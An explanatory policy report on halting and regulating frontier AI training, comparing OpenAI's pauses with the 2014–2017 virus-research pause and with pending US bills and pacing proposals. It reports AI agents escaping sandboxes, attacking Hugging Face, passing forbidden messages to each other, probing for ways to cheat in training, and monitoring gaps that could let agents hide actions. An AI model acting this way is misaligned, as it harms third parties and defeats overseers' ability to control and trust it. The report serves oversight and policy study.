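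OpenAI stopped the run, then went much further than it had in the summer by pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI could restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems to look for others. OpenAI also abandoned the training of the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

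OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The exercise also uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the pause had some benefit for people outside the company. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use of the models resumed the same day.

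The September conditions were much more specific than the condition for the largest run, which helps explain why the halt lasted only 11 days. Engineers can test whether a known gap is closed, but there is no comparable test for whether a model is aligned.

Kahn concludes from the September escape that the August improvements were insufficient. The summer pause seems to have improved detection more than containment or shutdown. In July OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, whereas in September its monitoring raised an alarm within minutes.

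OpenAI itself decided when it had met its conditions for restarting training, and it did not describe the restart publicly until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of the company's monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that they had not verified the patches. These weaknesses were separate from the September flaw, and no outside body is known to have checked OpenAI's repair of that flaw before training restarted.

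Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops. During the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, because a run would stop unless someone could show that it should continue. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

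### Why the US government stopped virus experiments

Virologists sometimes alter a virus to learn which changes would make it more dangerous to people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as humans. The experiments could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but an infected laboratory worker might start a pandemic. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but their voluntary halt lasted about a year.

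Several accidents in 2014 made the danger harder to dismiss. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, may have been exposed to live anthrax. The agency admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

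On 17 October 2014 the White House halted new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding, including private funding, to pause voluntarily. Work on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless it was likely to have either effect.

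The government restricted the experiments themselves because the feared accident would happen in the laboratory. Health regulators already decided which vaccines could go on sale, but their approval would come long after a researcher had handled the altered virus, and many of the experiments never led to a product. A release licence for AI has the same limitation when the danger comes from a model in training.

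The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. Some of the exempted research developed mice for testing treatments for MERS, which was killing people at the time. A complete ban would have blocked that work too, whereas the exemptions let officials correct a rule that had covered too much.

Experts disagreed widely about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, using different assumptions about his laboratory's precautions, calculated that an infection that spread to others would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Officials therefore had to decide without an agreed estimate, as they would with AI.

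The absence of a pandemic from these laboratories also does not show that the pause worked. If each of the 11 projects that stayed halted counts as one laboratory, Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure implies about a 3.4% chance of a pandemic had the work continued during the 38-month pause (1 − 0.999^35). On that estimate, the chance of no pandemic even without the pause was about 97%. Avoiding a 3.4% chance of a pandemic could still have been well worth the pause.

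### The review system that replaced the pause

The government used the pause to commission a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages and to consult its biosecurity advisers. In 2016 the advisers concluded that only a small share of the experiments needed extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a system for reviewing those experiments individually.

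Under the new system, a panel of government experts reviewed risky proposals before the department funded them. It considered whether the expected benefits justified the danger, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. Approval to train AI models would work similarly.

Critics found several gaps in the system. NIH decided which proposals to send to the panel, and by early 2021 it had sent only three. The department did not publish the panel's membership or its detailed reviews. The rules also applied only to research the department funded, which excluded private research and foreign laboratories without American grants. In 2022, when Boston University researchers combined parts of two versions of the COVID-19 virus, the university argued that they had not needed federal permission because it had paid for the experiments itself.

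Even American-funded research could be hard to supervise abroad. During the pause, NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, continue research on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. EcoHealth had to stop and notify NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH accused the group of failing to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker. EcoHealth disputed this, and NIH said the viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic. A stopping rule is weak when the funder relies mainly on the researchers to report the results that would trigger it.

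In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy covering more pathogens and more funding agencies, due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it did, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order:

- ended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in countries such as China and Iran, and in others with inadequate oversight;
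- suspended such federally funded research in the United States until a new policy was ready;
- gave officials 120 days to write that policy, and 180 days to propose a way of governing research without federal funding;
- allowed agencies to bar violators from federal research grants for up to five years.

By July 2025 NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might fall under the order, including research on tuberculosis. The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, so the second halt began to run past its timetable, much as the voluntary flu pause had in 2012. When a halt lasts until officials finish writing rules, researchers cannot control when they resume, however safe their laboratory is.

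### Comparing the halts

| | OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Virus research, 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The company | The company | The White House and funding agencies |
| Length | Two weeks for the main pause; longer for some work | 11 days | About 38 months |
| Who could check | OpenAI | OpenAI | Funders, largely through researchers' reports |
| What fell outside | Smaller runs, product work and rival developers | Less capable models and rival developers | Privately funded work, foreign work without US money and exempted projects |
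| What ended it | New safeguards, though the largest run stayed on hold | Repairs and simulated attacks | A new review system |

All three halts were feasible partly because the decision-maker controlled something the researchers needed. OpenAI controlled its own computers, and the US government controlled grants. A government that wanted to stop frontier AI training would have less control, since companies pay for most of it themselves. It would need a law, or power over the supply of chips. It would also need political will. Condon writes that Trump told reporters during the September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

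The number of projects also matters. NIH could list 21 projects and consider them individually. Large AI training runs are also few enough for a regulator to list, at least while they need huge clusters of chips. The virus pause did not need to cover all of virology, but a general halt to AI progress would have to cover smaller runs and research on better methods. OpenAI continued some of that work during its summer pause.

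Supporters of development restrictions can fairly cite these cases against the claim that nobody can stop research once it is under way. OpenAI stopped despite a fierce commercial race, and its September pause led to the discovery and repair of flaws that might have allowed another escape. The virus pause gave the government time to replace scattered decisions with a review process, though that process had large gaps.

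The cases give less support to a long halt. OpenAI's two main pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public models when Moonshot published its weights, so a competitor could close much of that gap during a few such pauses if it kept up its pace. The losses of a company that stops alone grow every week, and so does the temptation to accept weak evidence that it is safe to restart. The virus pause lasted much longer, but the halted laboratories did not risk losing billions of dollars in sales.

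A general halt looks even harder because rivals can carry on working. Anthropic kept training while OpenAI paused, and American funding rules never bound foreign laboratories that took no American money. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged the problem in August and called for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries", according to Forlini. An international halt would need some way for each country to check that the others were complying. None of these halts tested such a method, and even within a single company, outside evaluators could not confirm every repair.

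A government could make short halts more reliable without attempting a general halt. It could require a developer to stop training after a serious escape, name the fault it has to fix, and have an independent team test the repair before resuming. OpenAI voluntarily stopped and named the fault in September. An independent test would have mattered most in August, when the company restarted work with safeguards that failed five weeks later, though an outside team might also have missed the gap.

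## Bills before the US Congress in December 2026

No federal law makes an American developer stop training after a model escapes, or show its test results to a regulator before a release. Several states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, but these rely mainly on disclosure, with companies assessing risks, publishing how they manage them and reporting accidents. Three proposals that members of Congress put forward by early December 2026 would add a power to block dangerous models, and one would also let officials limit how fast AI abilities grow.

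### Disclosure laws in the states and Europe

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited companies from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's analysis of the next bill.

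The next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Such a company has to:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model;
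- send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A violation can cost up to $1 million. California cannot refuse a release or order a company to stop using a model. Because each company writes its own framework, the state mostly enforces promises that companies have chosen to make.

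New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

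The reports may not be enough to establish what went wrong. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a company must keep. Anthropic found its models' intrusions by searching its own records. A company that had deleted such records could not have done this, and most of its victims would never have known about the intrusions.

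The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring the developer of a model above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model after release, but companies don't need a licence to release one. Most of the developer's duties begin only when a company puts a model on the European market.

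According to CSIS, the state laws and the international rules have converged on safety frameworks that companies adopt and publish. Two states may now go further. California officials recommended in November that the state set its own baseline safety standards, and the Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk.

### How the federal proposals became stronger

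In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft's main requirements are that developers publish safety reports before releasing new frontier models, report accidents to CAISI and undergo audits by private "independent verification organizations" that CAISI has licensed. Industry critics called the audits aggressive.

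The draft would also have overridden many state laws, which caused the fiercest argument. LawAI, a legal research group, advised Congress not to pass the draft, but thought a similar bill with stronger federal powers and less interference with the states would be an excellent first step.

Obernolte and Trahan then cut the draft down to its rules on frontier developers and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with an emergency power attached. The bill would still stop states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports.

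The summer's incidents changed what politicians were willing to support. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm wrote to Senate leaders, asking for binding government standards and independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, 2026). That month Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

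*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
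| Form | Bill introduced on 3 December | Bill revised from the July version | Discussion draft |
| Main point of control | Approval before release | Audits and a power to block dangerous models | Tests before internal use and before release |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | A model needs approval | None | The government sets them |
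| Limits on the growth of abilities | None | None | CAISI can require them |

### What each proposal would require

**The MONITOR Act** is the only one of the three that creates a full release licence. A developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it, based on evidence from independent testers. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. A company that now gets a phone call asking it to wait would instead file an application, and could challenge the decision under the statute.

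In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had instead praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and making every developer accept them. These monitors could watch internal models day to day, which a release licence does not provide for.

**The FRONTIER Act** relies on audits. Many of the details here come from the July version, and Trahan may have changed some of them in the revision. That version covered developers based on how much they spend on AI research and development, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed. One sponsor said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that only "the handful of companies" at the frontier would qualify. The largest spenders would have the most duties, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and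 continuing assessments.

The FRONTIER Act would give companies 72 hours to report an incident, and some incidents would count even if nobody was harmed. That matters for cases like OpenAI's in May and June, when agents were leaving each other forbidden messages but had not yet attacked anyone. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. California's law allows $1 million for a violation.

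According to the same summary, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's models when there is an imminent risk of catastrophe. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, notes that these orders could also cover internal models. The revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models. But without binding federal standards, an auditor would mainly check a company against its own plans, and officials would have no agreed minimum standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

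**The SAFE AI Act** has the widest reach. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors also promise fines and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

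The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If the final text makes liability as strict as that description suggests, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI had been careless. Liability gives a company a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. It works poorly when victims do not notice an intrusion or cannot tell whose model was responsible, and Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI came forward. It also cannot deter a company from risking more damage than the company could pay for.

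All three bills would have difficulty regulating open-weight models, because no emergency order can recall files that people have already downloaded. A law that covers only the biggest spenders would also miss a small group that downloads a model and retrains it for hacking. None of the bills could make Moonshot ask for permission to publish the next Kimi, although Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host it.

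### Limits on how fast abilities grow

The SAFE AI Act is the first of these bills to directly address the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit the inputs they use to build frontier models, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

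A limit on growth needs a measure of ability. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GPT-5.5 scored five points more in April 2026 than GPT-5.4 had in March. If CAISI had allowed three points of growth a quarter, OpenAI would have had to hold GPT-5.5 back until about August. But some scores are based on so few tests that an error of two or three points could have determined whether OpenAI had to wait. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests that count, or make rapid progress in an area the index leaves out.

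Limits on inputs are easier to check than limits on ability because officials can count chips and hours, but input limits control ability less directly. Post-training alone can bring large gains, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A regulator would probably have to combine both, using computing power to decide which projects to inspect and tests to decide whether a project may continue.

A rule requiring "meaningful" human oversight would also need to define the term. If one engineer approves the plans of 200 agents each morning, the engineer is formally in charge but has little idea what the agents are doing. The rule would have to say how much of the work someone must check.

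A narrower House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track the extent to which AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill would not slow development, but CAISI could hardly set a sensible limit without that information.

### A dangerous model that its developer never releases

The three proposals would treat a large American developer very differently if it trained a model that could break into well-protected networks, used the model for its own research, and never applied to release it.

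The MONITOR Act's licence would not apply to a model used only internally, because there would be no release to approve. Officials could act against such a model only if the bill's evaluations and its power to block dangerous models extended to internal use. In the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the only bill with tests before internal deployment. An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the same weakness as the MONITOR Act. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the building of superintelligence, criticises the earlier bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use.

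The FRONTIER Act would apply to the company because the duties it imposes depend on spending, not release. Assuming the revised bill keeps the July provisions, the company would need a risk framework and an independent audit, and would have to report serious incidents. If officials learned that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could order the company to stop using it.

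But officials would first have to find out about the model. An auditor might learn of it months after the company began using it, and a worried employee would have no protected way to warn the government. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July version for giving whistleblowers no route to report violations.

Once the SAFE AI Act was fully in force, government evaluators would test the model before the company used it. If the model failed to meet the standards, the company could not use it. CAISI could also have slowed the project earlier by limiting growth in hacking ability.

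| | Before internal use begins | While the company uses the model | What the government could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nothing beyond the company's own framework | Regular summaries of risk; incident reports | Fines for breaking the law |
| MONITOR Act | No licence needed | Depends on how far evaluations cover internal models | A block on any release |
| FRONTIER Act | The company's risk framework | Audits; incident reports within 72 hours | Suspension of internal use in an emergency |
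| SAFE AI Act, first 18 months | No tests yet | Little beyond existing law | An emergency halt |
| SAFE AI Act, later | Government tests against binding standards | Evaluators on site; required human oversight | A halt, or limits on further growth |

Even the SAFE AI Act might not cover a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing that model when the attack began. If "internal deployment" means use for ordinary work, the act would apply only after the most dangerous stage. To cover such a model, the definition would have to include any run in which a model can execute code, or the safety standards would have to also apply to testing and training.

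An order to stop using a model leaves its weights on the company's disks, where thieves can still reach them. When officials issue such an order, they would also need the power to require the company to improve security or delete the weights.

Emergency powers raise a different worry because nobody has settled what counts as an emergency. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November commentary from Bureau of AI on the federal and Californian proposals, argues that a shutdown power needs defined evidence, a named decision-maker and a rehearsed procedure. The Fable 5 shutdown in June had none of these. A vague emergency power could let an official act just as Lutnick did, but with a stronger legal basis.

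Definitions can take years to settle. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the meaning of a reportable incident was still unsettled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Whether regulators could do the work

The institute was reviewing a proposed framework centered on a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's ability to finish evaluations on time.

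A rough calculation shows how much work a licence would create. Suppose that six developers each submit a new model every two months, which makes 36 reviews a year. If each review took 3,000 hours, in line with the outside testing of Fable 5, the 36 reviews would take 108,000 hours, or about 60 full-time testers. At $300,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $18 million. That is more than CAISI's whole budget of $15 million, before it had paid for any computing power or for anyone to visit a developer. (The number of models, the hours and the salaries are assumptions.)

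If CAISI could afford only 40 testers, it would complete 24 reviews a year. Under a law that lets developers proceed when CAISI misses a deadline, a third of all models would reach the public unreviewed. A law that makes developers wait would create a backlog of 12 models in the first year, equal to six months' work, and the backlog would keep growing. Only more money and staff would prevent both outcomes.

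The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That would easily pay for the 60 testers. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The government would also have to compete for specialists with companies that pay far more.

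The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would avoid some of this by leaving the tests to independent organisations, which can pay market salaries and grow with demand. Keeping these organisations independent would be difficult. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rely on tests that the companies run themselves or buy from a tester of their choice. An auditor with only six possible clients could lose much of its income by offending a few of them. The July FRONTIER Act tried to guard against this by requiring the government's auditors to report to Congress every year on whether the testing organisations remained independent of the AI industry.

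The SAFE AI Act would make the government do the testing, so it would need the largest public workforce. Its evaluators would get better information by seeing a model throughout its development, not only at the end. They might also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, a familiar problem with inspectors who spend years at one company. Moving them between developers would help, but with each move they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful.

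### Eighteen months

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 September 2028.

In the 18 months before December 2026, OpenAI went from the models that preceded GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. About seven months passed between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's September pause, so a similar series of events could happen twice during the bill's delay. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

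Eighteen months is fairly quick by the standards of other regulators. The European Commission got its power to fine AI developers two years after the AI Act came into force. China's national standard for testing AI services took effect more than two years after the rules it supports. A new agency has to hire people, write standards and hear objections. A standard written in three months might be too vague to enforce or might test for the wrong dangers.

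But some parts of the bill don't need a finished standard. Congress could require incident reports, secure test environments and access for evaluators within a few months, and delay the limits on growth until CAISI can measure it. Otherwise the government would have to rely on its emergency power for a year and a half, with few inspectors to detect an emergency.

### Prospects

None of the proposals is likely to become law in 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The July FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 other AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

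The Senate had moved no faster. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in September the Senate had before it a bill from John Kennedy to require an AI "kill switch", one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Hawley, with no timetable for a vote on any of them. These senators span almost the whole range of American politics, so concern about AI is not confined to one party, but agreement on a particular bill is much harder to find.

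Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help these mostly Democratic bills. The bills will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. They will also need either the signature of President Trump, who has rejected slowing AI, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

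State law may be the hardest issue to settle. Obernolte has long wanted one national rule in place of many state rules, and the June and July versions gave him part of that in exchange for federal oversight. The December proposals leave the states free to go further. This pleases the groups that opposed the earlier drafts, but it removes the main benefit that companies and sceptical Republicans would have gained from a federal law. A compromise might override state rules only where the federal rule is at least as strong, though the two sides would then argue about how to compare them.

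A state could act before Congress does. The Massachusetts proposal for independent tests is part of an economic development bill, and the state's House passed a version that leaves it out. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers have until 5 January to agree on a final text, or the bill will expire too.

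## Waiting periods and approval before training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026, three days before Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The essay outlines a law that would slow AI development without stopping it. The law would give officials power over training and internal use, which a release licence leaves to the developer.

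### From an open letter to an outline for a law

The word "pacing" became common in July. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller developers, according to *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 a day later.

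The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signers asked for the means to slow this research down rather than for an immediate slowdown, which probably helped people at rival companies agree on the letter. OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI might one day speed up research so much that the world would need to control the pace.

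The letter did not settle what the tools would be or who would decide to use them. As late as November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knew what pacing meant in practice.

Amodei's outline is a partial answer. It has five requirements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

| Requirement | What would happen | What a release licence would miss |
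|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents | A model that the company never offers to the public |
| Outside testing | Government agencies or licensed testers examine the model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release | Danger that arises before an application for release |
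| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with roughly an employee's access | Warning signs that the company overlooks or keeps quiet |
| A waiting period | For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company may not use a much stronger model to improve future ones | A rapid series of models, each helping to build the next |
| Pacing | The government blocks training or use above certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match | Abilities that outgrow a company's defences during development |

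The Hugging Face attack shows why embedded evaluators might matter. One OpenAI team had noticed agents' forbidden messages in May, but the staff who handled the July outage did not understand what such messages meant. An evaluator who followed both teams might have made the connection, though this is speculation. No release application would have brought both facts to the same person's attention.

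The power to block training is the most forceful part of the plan. Amodei wants decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process". The Commerce Department did not offer Anthropic such a process when it forced the company to withdraw Fable 5. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but expects disputes under any process, because the science of assessing AI risks is too immature to settle them.

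### Amodei's case against a general pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and Amodei thinks developers can build it safely. According to the essay, Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely.

The first reason depends on the size of the American lead. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A slowdown could shrink that lead, and a pause of several years would erase it unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

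But this is also a problem for Amodei's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that safety work needed time to catch up, and hoped that pacing would buy "an extra year or two". A lead of six to twelve months does not cover that. Amodei would therefore combine the new law with tighter export controls on China and seek coordination with its government. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that a slower American frontier would leave Chinese companies less to distill or steal.

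Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Neither can show how long the remaining safety work will take. Amodei's plan looks reasonable if it takes a year, but only postpones the problem if it takes ten.

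### Steps towards a permit to train

Amodei's risk assessments would begin when training does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains how such a requirement could grow into training approval. Governments often find out what a model can do only after its training, when a thief could already take it. They can find out beforehand how much computing power a company plans to use, so a threshold in FLOP decides which projects need attention. The process would then develop as follows:

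1. **Notice.** The company tells the government that it is planning a large training run. Officials learn how many such runs there are and where they will take place, but cannot refuse one.
2. **Risk assessment.** The company also submits evidence about the abilities and dangers it expects, its protection against theft and its plans for testing. Independent assessors comment. The submission could take the form of a safety case, as it does for a nuclear power plant.
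3. **Permit.** The company may not start until a regulator is satisfied that the risks are low. Only at this step does the burden of proof fall on the company.

After a permit, tests would continue during the run, and the company would still need a separate decision on release.

A permit system also has to detect companies that never apply. One proposal is for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would not answer in time. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing, so the company could keep its methods secret. Governments could also require companies to take part before they can get access to large numbers of advanced chips.

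The proposal dates from 2024, when it was reasonable to expect each leading company to do a frontier training run once or twice a year. At that rate, six companies would have needed at most 12 permits a year. Developers now improve their models much more often, so the regulator would need either more staff or a broader kind of permit.

### Evidence about a model that does not exist yet

A safety case for a finished model can include tests of it, but before training, a company has to rely on other evidence, mainly forecasts, security plans and agreed stopping points.

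To forecast a model's performance before training it, a developer trains several smaller models with increasing amounts of compute, measures how well each predicts unseen text, and extends the trend. Suppose the prediction error is 3.0 for the smallest model, 2.7 for one trained with ten times as much compute, and 2.43 for one trained with a hundred times as much. The error falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, so the developer can expect an error of about 2.19 for a model trained with a thousand times as much.

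The prediction error does not show whether the model will be able to break into a computer network. If the three small models succeed in 0%, 0% and 1% of hacking tasks, there is no reliable trend, and the next model might succeed in 2% or 40%.

Security plans are a more reliable basis for approval because they don't depend on what the model turns out to be like. A regulator can hire people to try to break into the data centre before it holds any weights worth stealing, and refuse the permit if they succeed. This avoids the main weakness of security conditions in a release licence, which apply only after the weights have been exposed to theft for months.

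**Stopping points** are results that the company agrees in advance will halt the training run. For example, a saved copy of the model might take over a test network, or attempts to escape the sandbox might increase from one check to the next. Stopping points need to be measurable, unlike the "more evidence of alignment" that OpenAI wanted before its largest run.

Checks during training can partly make up for a bad forecast. In a hypothetical 100-day run, a model unexpectedly becomes able to break into protected networks on day 55. A company that tests only the finished model would have a dangerous system on its computers for 45 days without knowing it. If the company instead tests a saved copy every ten days, and each test has a 70% chance of revealing the ability, the chance of discovery by day 80 is about 97% (1 − 0.3^3). This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. In reality,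 if the first test misses the ability because the testers didn't give the model the right tools, later tests will probably miss it too.

Partly trained models can also seem weaker than they are, because post-training brings out many of their abilities. The checks therefore have to continue through reinforcement learning, when OpenAI's agents learned to probe their surroundings for ways to cheat.

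*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against relying on safety cases at all. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so regulators would have to make loosely reasoned judgments under heavy commercial pressure. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, but with official approval. Companies might also avoid the tests most likely to reveal problems, such as hacking tests, if a bad result could halt their work.

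This criticism is strongest for step 3, when officials would have to predict the behaviour of a model that hasn't been trained yet. It applies much less to an inspection of the data centre or to a clear-cut stopping point. A regulator can also choose the tests, so that companies can't leave out the inconvenient ones. But Westover points out that stopping only when a particular model looks dangerous may be too late, because the company will already have made the discoveries that led to that model, and somebody could steal them.

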